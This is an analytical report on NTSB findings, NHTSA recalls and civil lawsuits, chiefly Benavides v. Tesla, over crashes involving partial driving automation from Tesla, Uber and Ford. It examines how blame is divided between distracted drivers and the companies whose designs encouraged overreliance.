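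It also found that long spells of distraction are a typical effect of automation complacency, and that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it. The company lacked proper procedures for assessing risk and had no staff with a background in safety management. A cabin camera filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked what they were doing. The company had also removed the second operator from each car.

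Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as calling the failures of both operator and machine "symptoms of a deeper problem". In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), he described the collision as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. The board then voted 3–0 to name the operator's failure as the probable cause and Uber's decisions as contributing factors.

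### Seven crashes compared

The other four crashes all involved Teslas on Autopilot. In Williston and Delray Beach, a truck crossed the car's path and neither the driver nor the car reacted. In Culver City, California, a Tesla hit the back of a stationary fire truck. The driver had been busy with the radio, a bagel and coffee, according to E&E News' *Feds*, and the NTSB cited both his inattention and a design that let him disengage from driving.

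The crash in Mountain View, California, is the exception to the usual order of causes. Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the area where an exit ramp divides from the highway, and the car hit a barrier. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed that steering first, followed by the inaction of the driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone.

| Crash | The humans | The company | Regulators and public bodies | Recommendations |
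|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 (Tesla) | Probable cause: truck driver did not yield; car driver inattentive through overreliance | Contributing to the overreliance: a design that allowed long disengagement | Not named in the cause | Seven new, two repeated. Record automation data; confine systems to suitable roads; detect inattention better |
| Culver City, 2018 (Tesla) | Inattention, overreliance and use contrary to the maker's warnings | A design that let the driver disengage | Not named in the cause | Williston requests to carmakers still open |
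| Mountain View, 2018 (Tesla) | Probable cause, second: no response, through distraction and overreliance | Probable cause, first: Autopilot's steering. Contributing: ineffective driver monitoring | Contributing to the injuries: state agencies left a damaged crash barrier unrepaired | Nine new, seven repeated. Set monitoring standards; examine Autopilot for defects |
| Tempe, 2018 (Uber) | Probable cause: operator distracted by her phone. Contributing: impaired pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk | Contributing: poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency | Contributing: Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing | Six. Require safety self-assessments before tests on public roads |
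| Delray Beach, 2019 (Tesla) | Probable cause: truck driver did not yield; car driver inattentive through overreliance | Contributing: a design that allowed disengagement; failure to confine the system to suitable roads | Contributing: NHTSA had no method of verifying such safeguards | Williston requests to carmakers still open |
| San Antonio, 2024 (Ford) | Probable cause: driver distracted, through overreliance. Contributing: position of the stopped car | Contributing: systems unable to detect and respond to the stopped car | Not named in the cause; findings criticise federal inaction | Six new and one repeated, covering both Ford crashes. Record and report automation data; improve monitoring; limit speeding; issue federal guidelines |
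| Philadelphia, 2024 (Ford) | Probable cause: driver impaired and distracted, through overreliance and misuse. Contributing: speeding | Contributing: poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise | Not named in the cause; findings criticise federal inaction | As for San Antonio |

### Recommendations and recalls

The NTSB cannot make anyone carry out its recommendations. After the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to develop something better than steering-wheel force sensors for detecting whether drivers were paying attention. By March 2026 it had rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable. In 2020 it asked SAE International to help develop standards for driver monitoring, and six years later it closed the request with the note "No Response Received".

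Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can press a manufacturer to recall a model and, if necessary, order the recall. But it has to show a defect, and it can reach a different conclusion about the same crash. After the Williston crash, NHTSA noted that the Tesla's emergency braking system had given no warning and had not braked, and that the driver had taken no action. The agency closed the case in early 2017 without identifying a defect. It attributed the crash to the driver's inattention, as CCJ's *Reliance on autonomous systems the cause of fatal Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017) reported. Later that year, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on it.

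NHTSA investigated Autopilot again in 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. This investigation led to the recall over driver attention mentioned earlier. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it sent about two million cars a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy had worked, because cars with the update had continued to crash. The agency also objected that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it.

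The agency has since begun investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires the driver's constant supervision. In October 2024, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, it opened an investigation into how the system performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A year later it opened a second, into reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes of oncoming traffic. The agency can open an investigation without having found a defect.

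A recall can therefore reach millions of cars that a recommendation might not. But a recall that adds more alerts still relies on the driver to respond to them, and the San Antonio driver received two in the half minute before the crash.

### Whether the driver belongs first

In five of the seven statements, the company or its system appears only as a contributing factor. There is a reasonable case for that ranking. The board concluded that both Ford drivers had enough opportunity to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it. Other motorists had just done so, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control. The same design had also been used on thousands of uneventful trips. To explain why a crash happened on a particular night, it makes sense to look first at what was different that night, and a driver staring at a screen is a good candidate.

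Asking what would have prevented the crash doesn't produce the same ranking. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the Honda in San Antonio, or at least slowed down. A federal standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require automatic emergency braking to avoid a stationary car at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit at about 39 mph. According to the crash statistics the NTSB cites, that would cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Either an attentive driver or a car that met the standard could very likely have prevented the death.

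The board's recommendations also follow a different order from its causes. It issued six new ones in 2026, three to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the Department of Transportation, and did not ask drivers to pay more attention. The board explains why in its report, citing decades of research showing that people are "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". In the NTSB (2026) press release, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy also spoke about what manufacturers and regulators must do. Naming one driver's lapse as the cause explains that crash but does little to explain why such crashes keep happening.

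Part of the pattern seems to come from the format. A probable-cause statement tends to begin with the failure closest to the impact and work backwards through phrases such as "due to" and "stemming from". The San Antonio statement goes from the failure to respond, to the distraction, to the overreliance, and then stops. The next step back would be the reason the driver relied so heavily on the system, which probably involves the hands-free design and the lenient monitoring.

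But the board listed the machine first in the Mountain View crash, so the format does not dictate the order. This may be because Autopilot actively steered that car into danger, whereas in the other crashes the machine failed to stop. Where both the machine and the human failed to act, the board seems to list the human first because the human had the duty to watch. SAE's levels assign the same roles in advance, so the board's ordering is not independent evidence that this division of roles was sensible.

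The Tempe finding is the hardest to defend. Uber knew its system was unfinished, removed other safeguards, put one person in charge of catching the system's errors and rarely checked on her. It was also better placed to monitor her than any carmaker is to monitor a driver, since she worked for Uber and it had her on camera. She still chose to look at a phone while responsible for a moving car, and she deserves a good share of the blame, but it is much harder to see why her failure should be the cause and Uber's only a contributing factor.

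### What the cars did not record

Both readings of these crashes rest on incomplete evidence. In San Antonio, one module recorded the driver's eyes, but the module that should have recorded what the car had detected, and whether it had tried to warn him, saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a loss of electrical power, although police found the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. Investigators could therefore describe the driver's failure to a fifth of a second but could not say what the sensors had detected of the Honda. The evidence about the driver is also incomplete, because he declined to be interviewed by the board, and it never obtained records for his second phone.

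In Philadelphia the equivalent module did work, but Ford had designed it to store only the last two seconds before a crash. That was too short to show when the car ahead had swerved out of the way, and therefore how long the driver could see the Elantra. No part of the car recorded whether the speed-limit feature was on. The board inferred that it was off because the car was going faster than the feature would have allowed. That inference is sound, but the board could not have made it if she had been driving at 60.

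No federal rule requires carmakers to record whether partial automation was engaged. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. The company whose design is in question therefore controls much of the evidence about it. Another company might not cooperate, and a victim's family has far less leverage than a federal agency to obtain the data.

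The national figures are even less reliable. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes in which partial automation was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Much of the difference probably reflects how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars transmitted the information behind 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called.

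Crash counts are also hard to interpret without the number of miles people drove with the system on, which manufacturers do not have to report. With both figures, researchers could begin to compare supervised automation with ordinary driving on similar roads. A higher crash rate with the system on would make the case against the design much stronger, while a lower rate would let a manufacturer fairly argue that these drivers would have been distracted in any car. In one comparison cited by the NTSB, IIHS found that older BMWs and Nissans with partial automation had no lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. This is evidence against treating partial automation as a safety feature, but it does not show that partial automation causes crashes.

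In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand such crashes. It also asked NHTSA to make carmakers record that data and report the miles driven. The European Union has since required new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems. NHTSA planned to propose adding automation data to American crash recorders but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed its earlier requests and classified the responses as unacceptable. It then issued a new request for recording the data and immediately classified the response to that as unacceptable too.

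## Foreseeable misuse as a design defect: Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 collision in Key Largo, Florida. The NTSB never assigns carmakers a percentage of the blame for a crash. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached down for his phone, and he admitted fault within minutes. The dispute in *Benavides v. Tesla* was about foreseeable misuse, which means using a product wrongly in a way its maker could have expected and may have to design against.

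### Card Sound Road

George McGee had owned his 2019 Model S for about three months. He drove 100 miles between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area two or three times a week, and had bought Tesla's most advanced driving package to help with the trip. According to the car's logs, Autopilot was on for 84% to 91% of his driving time.

On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road that is mostly unlit and ends in a T-intersection. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, while the automatic steering stayed on. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

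Then he dropped his phone and reached for it on the floor. While he was looking down, the car detected a stop sign, the painted line at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot aborted, with no recorded reason, 1.65 seconds before impact, which at that speed was about 150 feet from the Tahoe. It displayed a visual alert. The Model S ran through the intersection and pushed the Tahoe into two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

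McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down for his phone. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

After three warnings for inattention, Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of the drive, which the parties called a "strikeout". The logs also showed that McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He had learned to restore Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use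 of the feature.

These facts come from the June 2025 order in which Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims should go to trial. At that stage, a judge reads the evidence in the way that most favors the plaintiffs (here Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon) and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for them. Bloom could therefore send a theory to the jury without accepting it herself. She also had to decide whether to allow testimony from the plaintiffs' two experts, Alan Moore, who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems.

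Because Florida's tests for a defective design cover foreseeable use, Tesla could not win just by proving that McGee had misused the car. But Tesla did not have to make the car foolproof, so the plaintiffs had to identify specific things it should have done differently.

### A road the manual ruled out

Tesla's owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, and told drivers not to use it where cyclists or pedestrians might be present. Card Sound Road had cyclists, pedestrians and cross traffic, and it had no central divider, yet the car let McGee switch Autosteer on there.

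The plaintiffs' experts said Tesla could easily have prevented this. The car already used its location and the class of road it was on to limit its speed. General Motors confined its Super Cruise system to controlled highways. The NTSB had asked carmakers for this kind of limit in 2017, after the Williston crash, and Tesla had not responded.

Tesla relied on the SAE guidance, under which the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use its features. In a motion asking Bloom to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and that only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by location. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so General Motors had a reason to be stricter. Tesla also said that its cameras followed lane markings and did not depend on a map, and that confining Autopilot to certain roads would have removed a safety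 feature from all other roads.

Bloom held that following industry practice is evidence that a design is sound but does not prove it. She pointed out that Tesla already blocked Autosteer or its cruise control when a door was open, a seat belt was unfastened, or the car was going faster than 90 mph. Tesla had therefore not left every decision about safe use to the driver, contrary to what its argument from the SAE guidance implied.

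Tesla fairly objected that nobody had shown that limiting where Autopilot could be used would make drivers safer overall. Showing this would require crash rates with and without Autopilot on the roads the limit would exclude, which the plaintiffs did not have. But they did have Tesla's manual, which told customers not to use Autopilot on those roads, so the company can hardly say that it did not foresee danger there.

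### A hand on the wheel

Autopilot judged whether a driver was paying attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. The logs showed that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, so Tesla argued that any flaw in the timing of its alerts was irrelevant. The plaintiffs replied that the system was defective because it treated McGee as attentive when he had a hand on the wheel but was searching the floor for his phone. Bloom agreed that a jury could find this to be a defect.

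Cummings testified that a camera watching the driver's face would have detected his inattention sooner. She also cited the NTSB's view, published before the crash, that force on the wheel is a poor measure of engagement. Tesla answered that only four cars in 2019 used driver-facing cameras, and that systems requiring hands on the wheel usually checked for that.

Moore argued that the strikeouts were too weak. If each one had suspended Autopilot for a week, he said, the strikeout earlier in the same drive would have kept the system off when McGee reached the intersection. If the threat of suspension had made McGee behave, he would have been watching the road. Tesla replied that a stricter rule would have changed the history of strikeouts, so nobody could say whether a suspension would have been in force that day. Bloom called this persuasive but left it to the jury.

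Moore had little support for his view of how drivers respond. His "empirical study" consisted of conversations with Tesla owners who had faced a similar lockout. Bloom agreed that this was not an empirical study but allowed him to testify from experience. She noted that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension itself. Moore's argument also leaves out a third possibility, that McGee, locked out of Autopilot, would have driven the car himself and dropped his phone anyway.

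The strikeouts are, though, about the best evidence of foreseeability a plaintiff could have. A manufacturer usually has to predict misuse from what it knows about drivers in general, but Tesla had a record of this driver repeatedly ignoring its warnings and of how he got around the penalty.

### What the car detected

Cummings reviewed the car's video and found that the car had detected the stop sign from about 61 metres away. Tesla's reconstruction placed the Tahoe roughly 42 metres beyond the sign, so the car was then about 103 metres from the impact. A car braking hard from 62 mph, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop. A warning at that moment would have given McGee two seconds to react, which is enough for a driver looking ahead but perhaps not for one bent towards the floor. If the car had braked by itself, it could have stopped well short of the Tahoe.

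Tesla answered that no car on sale in 2019 would have done either. Emergency braking at that time was designed to respond to the back of a vehicle in the same lane. Such systems could not reliably handle a parked car seen side-on, at night, beyond the end of the road, and a car that braked for every such object would sometimes brake needlessly and cause other crashes. Tesla also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and said that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and did not control the brakes.

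To prove the point, Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019. Bloom excluded his first set of tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because they were too unlike the crash. She admitted the tests he ran at night and at the speed of the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the test cars had their driver assistance switched off, but the two sides disagreed about how much of Autopilot was still working once McGee pressed the pedal. Bloom left that question to the jury.

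She also held that the plaintiffs did not have to name a car that would have stopped. Under the consumer-expectation test, they needed to show only that an ordinary buyer would have expected Tesla's car to warn or brake. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that the radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking. He added that the system did not need to recognise the object, which might be a pile-up or "an alien spaceship".

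Without statements like that, this theory would be weak. Florida law tells juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made, and an ordinary buyer has little reason to expect something that no car can do. Tesla made that argument after the trial. It is convincing about the engineering but less so about buyers' expectations, because a seller can lead its customers to expect more than the technology can deliver.

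### Warnings, training and marketing

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she held that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. The name "Autopilot" might itself mislead drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Tesla could fairly reply that 93% did not, but 7% of a popular car's customers is still a large number of drivers.

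The messages on the car's display told drivers what to do without naming the danger, so Bloom ruled that a jury could find them inadequate. The manual was much better, warning over several pages of serious injury or death and stating that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for an object only partly in the lane. McGee had never read it. Under Florida law that would normally defeat a claim about the wording, but the manual was available only in electronic form, and Cummings said it was hard to reach on the touchscreen. Bloom therefore let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it.

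McGee testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even after reading the warnings. The plaintiffs cited this as evidence that the warnings were inadequate, but it also weakens their claim, because it suggests that displaying the same words more prominently would not have prevented the crash.

Cummings noted that Tesla required no tutorial and that Tesla's own experts accepted that drivers learn the system mainly by trial and error. Bloom admitted this opinion but excluded Moore's opinion on training because he never explained what training was missing or how it would have helped. She also excluded his view that releasing "beta" software was dangerous because he had not established what Tesla meant by "beta".

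The plaintiffs had many examples of Tesla's marketing to show. A Tesla commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of it were staged, and one car crashed during filming. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Musk compared human drivers to elevator operators and predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks about the car, and he said Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy it. This did not matter for the warning claim, because the test is what would be obvious to a reasonable person, not what one driver had heard. But a claim of negligent misrepresentation in Florida requires that the injured person relied on the false statement, and the two bystanders had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bloom dismissed that claim, so the marketing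 could help the plaintiffs only as evidence on their other claims.

She also dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from the one Tesla had meant to build. The plaintiffs had asked her not to dismiss it yet because experts have not settled whether a mistake in developing AI software is a design flaw or a manufacturing flaw. Bloom replied that they still needed evidence, even though the technology was new and complex. The design defect and failure-to-warn claims went to the jury.

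### Whether the design caused the crash

Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. A rule that put the whole loss on whoever had the last chance to prevent it would have cleared Tesla, and it would clear the manufacturer in nearly every case of this kind, because the manufacturer is never in the car. Tesla's chances to prevent the crash came earlier, when it decided where Autopilot would run, how the car would measure the driver's attention and what would happen to a driver with 23 strikeouts.

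Florida allows a crash to have more than one legal cause, so McGee's carelessness did not rule out the design as another cause, especially if the design made that carelessness likely. The plaintiffs argued that a driver's conduct relieves the manufacturer of all liability only when it is "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre", which dropping a phone is not.

They argued that if Autosteer had refused to work on Card Sound Road, McGee would have been steering for himself. In their view, he could not have looked at the floor for long without drifting out of his lane, so he would probably have kept his eyes up and seen the sign. Bloom accepted that a jury could reason this way. The month-long trial with Volvo drivers described earlier gives the argument some support.

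Tesla's best reply relied on testimony from the plaintiffs' own experts. Moore agreed that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have been using his phone without Autopilot. She knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Under Florida law, a judge must take the case from the jury if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced".

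This is a serious objection, because a design can cause many crashes without being the probable cause of any particular one. Suppose 100 drivers drop a phone on this road with Autopilot on and crash, and 60 of them would have crashed even if they had been steering. Keeping Autopilot off this road would prevent the other 40 crashes. But the odds are 60 to 40 that any one of those 100 drivers would have crashed anyway, so a plaintiff who can prove only that much should lose.

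The plaintiffs needed evidence about McGee himself, and the logs provided some. He triggered Tesla's inattention warnings about once every ten miles. But the car gave these warnings only while Autopilot was steering, so they cannot show whether he was more careful without it. His testimony that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle is probably better evidence, although he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

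The theories also differ in what a jury must guess. If the car should have braked by itself, the jury need not speculate about McGee's habits, because the brakes would have worked whatever he was doing. The braking theory is therefore the strongest on causation, but it is the weakest on whether there was a defect. The theory about the road has good evidence of a defect, since Tesla knew the danger and had the means to prevent it, but linking that defect to the crash means guessing what a distracted man would have done in a slightly different car.

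This matters on appeal because Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if any theory put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence. If Tesla is right, the plaintiffs have to defend every theory, not just their best one, on both defect and causation.

### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued the harm at about $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and the rest for the death of Benavides Leon. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who was not a defendant. Under Florida's several liability rule, Tesla owes only its 33% share, or about $42.57 million.

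The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The award is within the cap if a court multiplies the whole $129 million, which gives $387 million, but exceeds it if the court multiplies only Tesla's share, which gives $127.71 million.

| Basis for the award | Compensatory damages Tesla owes | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
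|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times the total harm | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| The same, with the total harm reduced to $69 million | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |
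| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |

Tesla argues for the cap based on its own share. It says constitutional due process requires an even lower limit, equal to the compensatory damages it owes. It also calls the compensatory figures excessive because the jury gave Angulo $16 million more than his lawyers had asked for. It proposes valuing the total harm at $69 million instead.

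If the cap on punitive damages is based on the company's share of compensatory damages, the driver's fault reduces Tesla's liability twice. Each percentage point of fault that the jury moves from Tesla to McGee takes $1.29 million off Tesla's compensatory damages and another $3.87 million off the most it can pay as punishment. This makes some sense, because it keeps the punishment in proportion to the harm for which the law holds the company responsible. But in a case about foreseeable misuse, if Tesla's wrong was to make careless driving more likely, it seems odd for the maximum punishment to shrink as the driver's carelessness grows.

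### The appeal

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's motion. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

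Tesla's post-trial motion sets out the objections it preserved for appeal. On liability, Tesla argues that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash, that no car of the time could have prevented it, and that the experts were speculating. Tesla also warns that carmakers will hold back new safety features if they must pay whenever a reckless driver abuses one.

Tesla also objects to some of what the jury heard. The plaintiffs' lawyers suggested that the company had covered up data from the car, although, according to Tesla, Bloom had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. They also brought up other Autopilot crashes, which Tesla calls too different to be relevant, and Musk's predictions about future cars. The objection to the predictions has some force where Musk was plainly talking about later technology, but much less against his statement about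 radar and braking, which described what the company was offering at the time.

The dispute over punitive damages is partly about *Tesla v. Banner*, a February 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over Autopilot. The court found that the system was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards. Tesla argues that the facts in *Benavides* are essentially the same and that a federal court applying Florida law must therefore reach the same result. Bloom had distinguished *Banner* before the trial because it arose at an earlier stage, when the plaintiff in that case had not yet gathered the kind of evidence that Bloom had in *Benavides*.

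That evidence included the NTSB's recommendation. Bloom reasoned that Tesla had been warned about the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, could have prevented it and chose not to, and that a jury could call this reckless disregard for life. She did not discuss the federal ban on using the board's reports in damages suits in that order, and she ruled separately on other disputes about what the jury could hear. Tesla now says that this part of the case failed at trial, along with the claim of a cover-up and the use of Musk's statements.

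Several outside groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a punitive award makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, not on its share of the fault relative to others, so a company could bear a third of the fault for a crash and still have been reckless. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, which addresses the legal test more directly. The US Chamber of Commerce also supports reversal in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed jointly with groups that represent insurers and technology companies and one that campaigns to limit lawsuits.

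The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the threefold cap, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They say that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply the state's limit.

In the trial court, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot. They said Tesla delayed fixing the problem until the 2023 recall so that its cars could keep collecting data to improve the product and increase profits. They argued that Florida law permits punishing a company that knows its product is likely to injure people and keeps selling it without making a feasible fix or giving an adequate warning. They also said the jury should decide how much McGee's conduct contributed.

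The punitive award looks more likely to be overturned than the finding of liability. It required clear and convincing evidence of conduct close to manslaughter, and a state appeals court has already refused to allow punitive damages in a case over the same technology. To overturn the finding that it was 33% at fault, Tesla must persuade the judges that no reasonable jury could have blamed the design at all, or that the trial was unfair. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the Eleventh Circuit had heard argument or decided the case.

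## How fault was divided in other civil cases

Few lawsuits over partial automation end the way *Benavides* did, with percentages of fault. In 2023, two California juries found no defect in Tesla's cars and so had no fault to divide, and Tesla has settled several other cases on confidential terms. These cases still suggest that the balance of blame between driver and company depends mainly on who is suing, whether the automation was on, what the driver understood about it and what the company knew.

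### Two juries that found no defect

Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a city street in 2019 when her Model S swerved into a curb. She sought more than $3 million, alleging that the airbag then opened so violently that it broke her jaw (Roy, Levine and Jin, 2023, *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash*). Tesla replied that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets, and the jury awarded her nothing.

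In *Hsu v. Tesla*, Hsu's lawyers asked the jury to judge Autopilot's design only by what ordinary consumers would expect, so the jury did not have to weigh it against a reasonable alternative, such as a system that refused to work on city streets. The trial judge, Rosen (2023), tentatively denied her a new trial. He pointed to her testimony that she knew she had to keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road. She had also contradicted herself about how the car hit the curb.

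The second case arose from a crash that killed Micah Lee in June 2019. He was driving his partner, Lindsay Molander, and her eight-year-old son home from dinner when his seven-week-old Model 3 turned sharply off a highway east of Los Angeles, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Molander and her son survived with severe injuries.

The two sides disagreed about whether Autopilot was on. The family's lawyers argued in their *Plaintiffs' and Cross-Complainant's Trial Brief* (MLG Attorneys at Law, 2023) that the car had held its speed without Lee pressing the accelerator, and that he had about 1.3 seconds to correct the sudden turn. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

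The jury also saw a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that identified an "incorrect steering command" as a problem. According to Carrier Management (2023), a Tesla lawyer said the analysis covered theoretical issues and did not identify a defect. Tesla later built a system to stop Autopilot from making the turn that caused the crash.

| Case | Issue | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Autopilot less safe than consumers would expect | No, unanimously |
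| Hsu | Airbag less safe than consumers would expect | No, unanimously |
| Hsu | Tesla made false statements to her | No, unanimously |
| Hsu | Tesla intentionally concealed facts from her | No, unanimously |
| Lee | Manufacturing defect affecting the steering | No, by 9 to 3 |
| Lee | Design defect | None: in the trial brief, but not put to the jury |

The jurors in Lee's case were asked whether the car had a manufacturing defect, a question poorly suited to software. A car has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended or from others of the same model. If every Model 3 could have made the same turn, a juror might believe that Autopilot caused the crash and still answer no. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who used to work for a self-driving car company, told Reuters that he would have found the question confusing as a juror. The jury reached its verdict on the fourth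 day of deliberations, with the minimum number of votes needed to decide a civil case in California. The verdict is weak evidence that the jurors thought Autopilot was safe.

### Drivers, passengers and bystanders

When a driver sues, her own conduct is judged too. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver given two-thirds of the fault, as in *Benavides*, would collect nothing in most states. California does not bar such claims, so Hsu could have recovered something even if the jury had found her 90% at fault, but she lost because the jury found no defect.

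Her conduct may also have influenced that finding. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla's warnings were clear and that driver distraction was to blame. Distraction would ordinarily bear on causation or her share of the fault, not on whether the car met consumers' expectations. But jurors do not always separate these questions, and a driver's carelessness can make the product seem free of defects.

Passengers should be in a better position than drivers, because they are not expected to watch the road. If the jury had found a defect and put most of the fault on Lee, Molander and her son could still have recovered damages from Tesla. In case of such a verdict, Tesla had brought its own claims against Lee's estate to make the estate contribute to any award. The same law firm represented the passengers and the estate, so it had little reason to argue that Lee and the steering system shared the blame.

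Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first of these trials with a third-party victim. It treats the Lee case as a suit by a driver who had been drinking, which overlooks the two passengers. They were blameless, but to win they still had to prove a defect. *Benavides* also differed in that its jury had detailed logs of the driver's behavior and could consider whether the design was at fault.

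Bystanders are the least likely to be blamed, but they can still share fault. In 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in June 2026 on undisclosed terms.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes evidence that could have helped the victim's daughter at trial. In crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving had failed to detect that glare or dust was impairing its cameras, or had alerted the driver too late. Tesla could have answered that the same sun had already caused human drivers to crash. But a system that cannot detect when its cameras are failing gives the driver supervising it little help when the driver most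 needs it.

The division of fault may also include a party that is no longer in the case. The family of Walter Huang, the driver killed in the Mountain View crash, sued Tesla. Tesla settled the day before the trial was due, as Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) reported. The family went to trial against Caltrans, the state transportation department, which had not repaired a damaged crash cushion at the barrier Huang hit.

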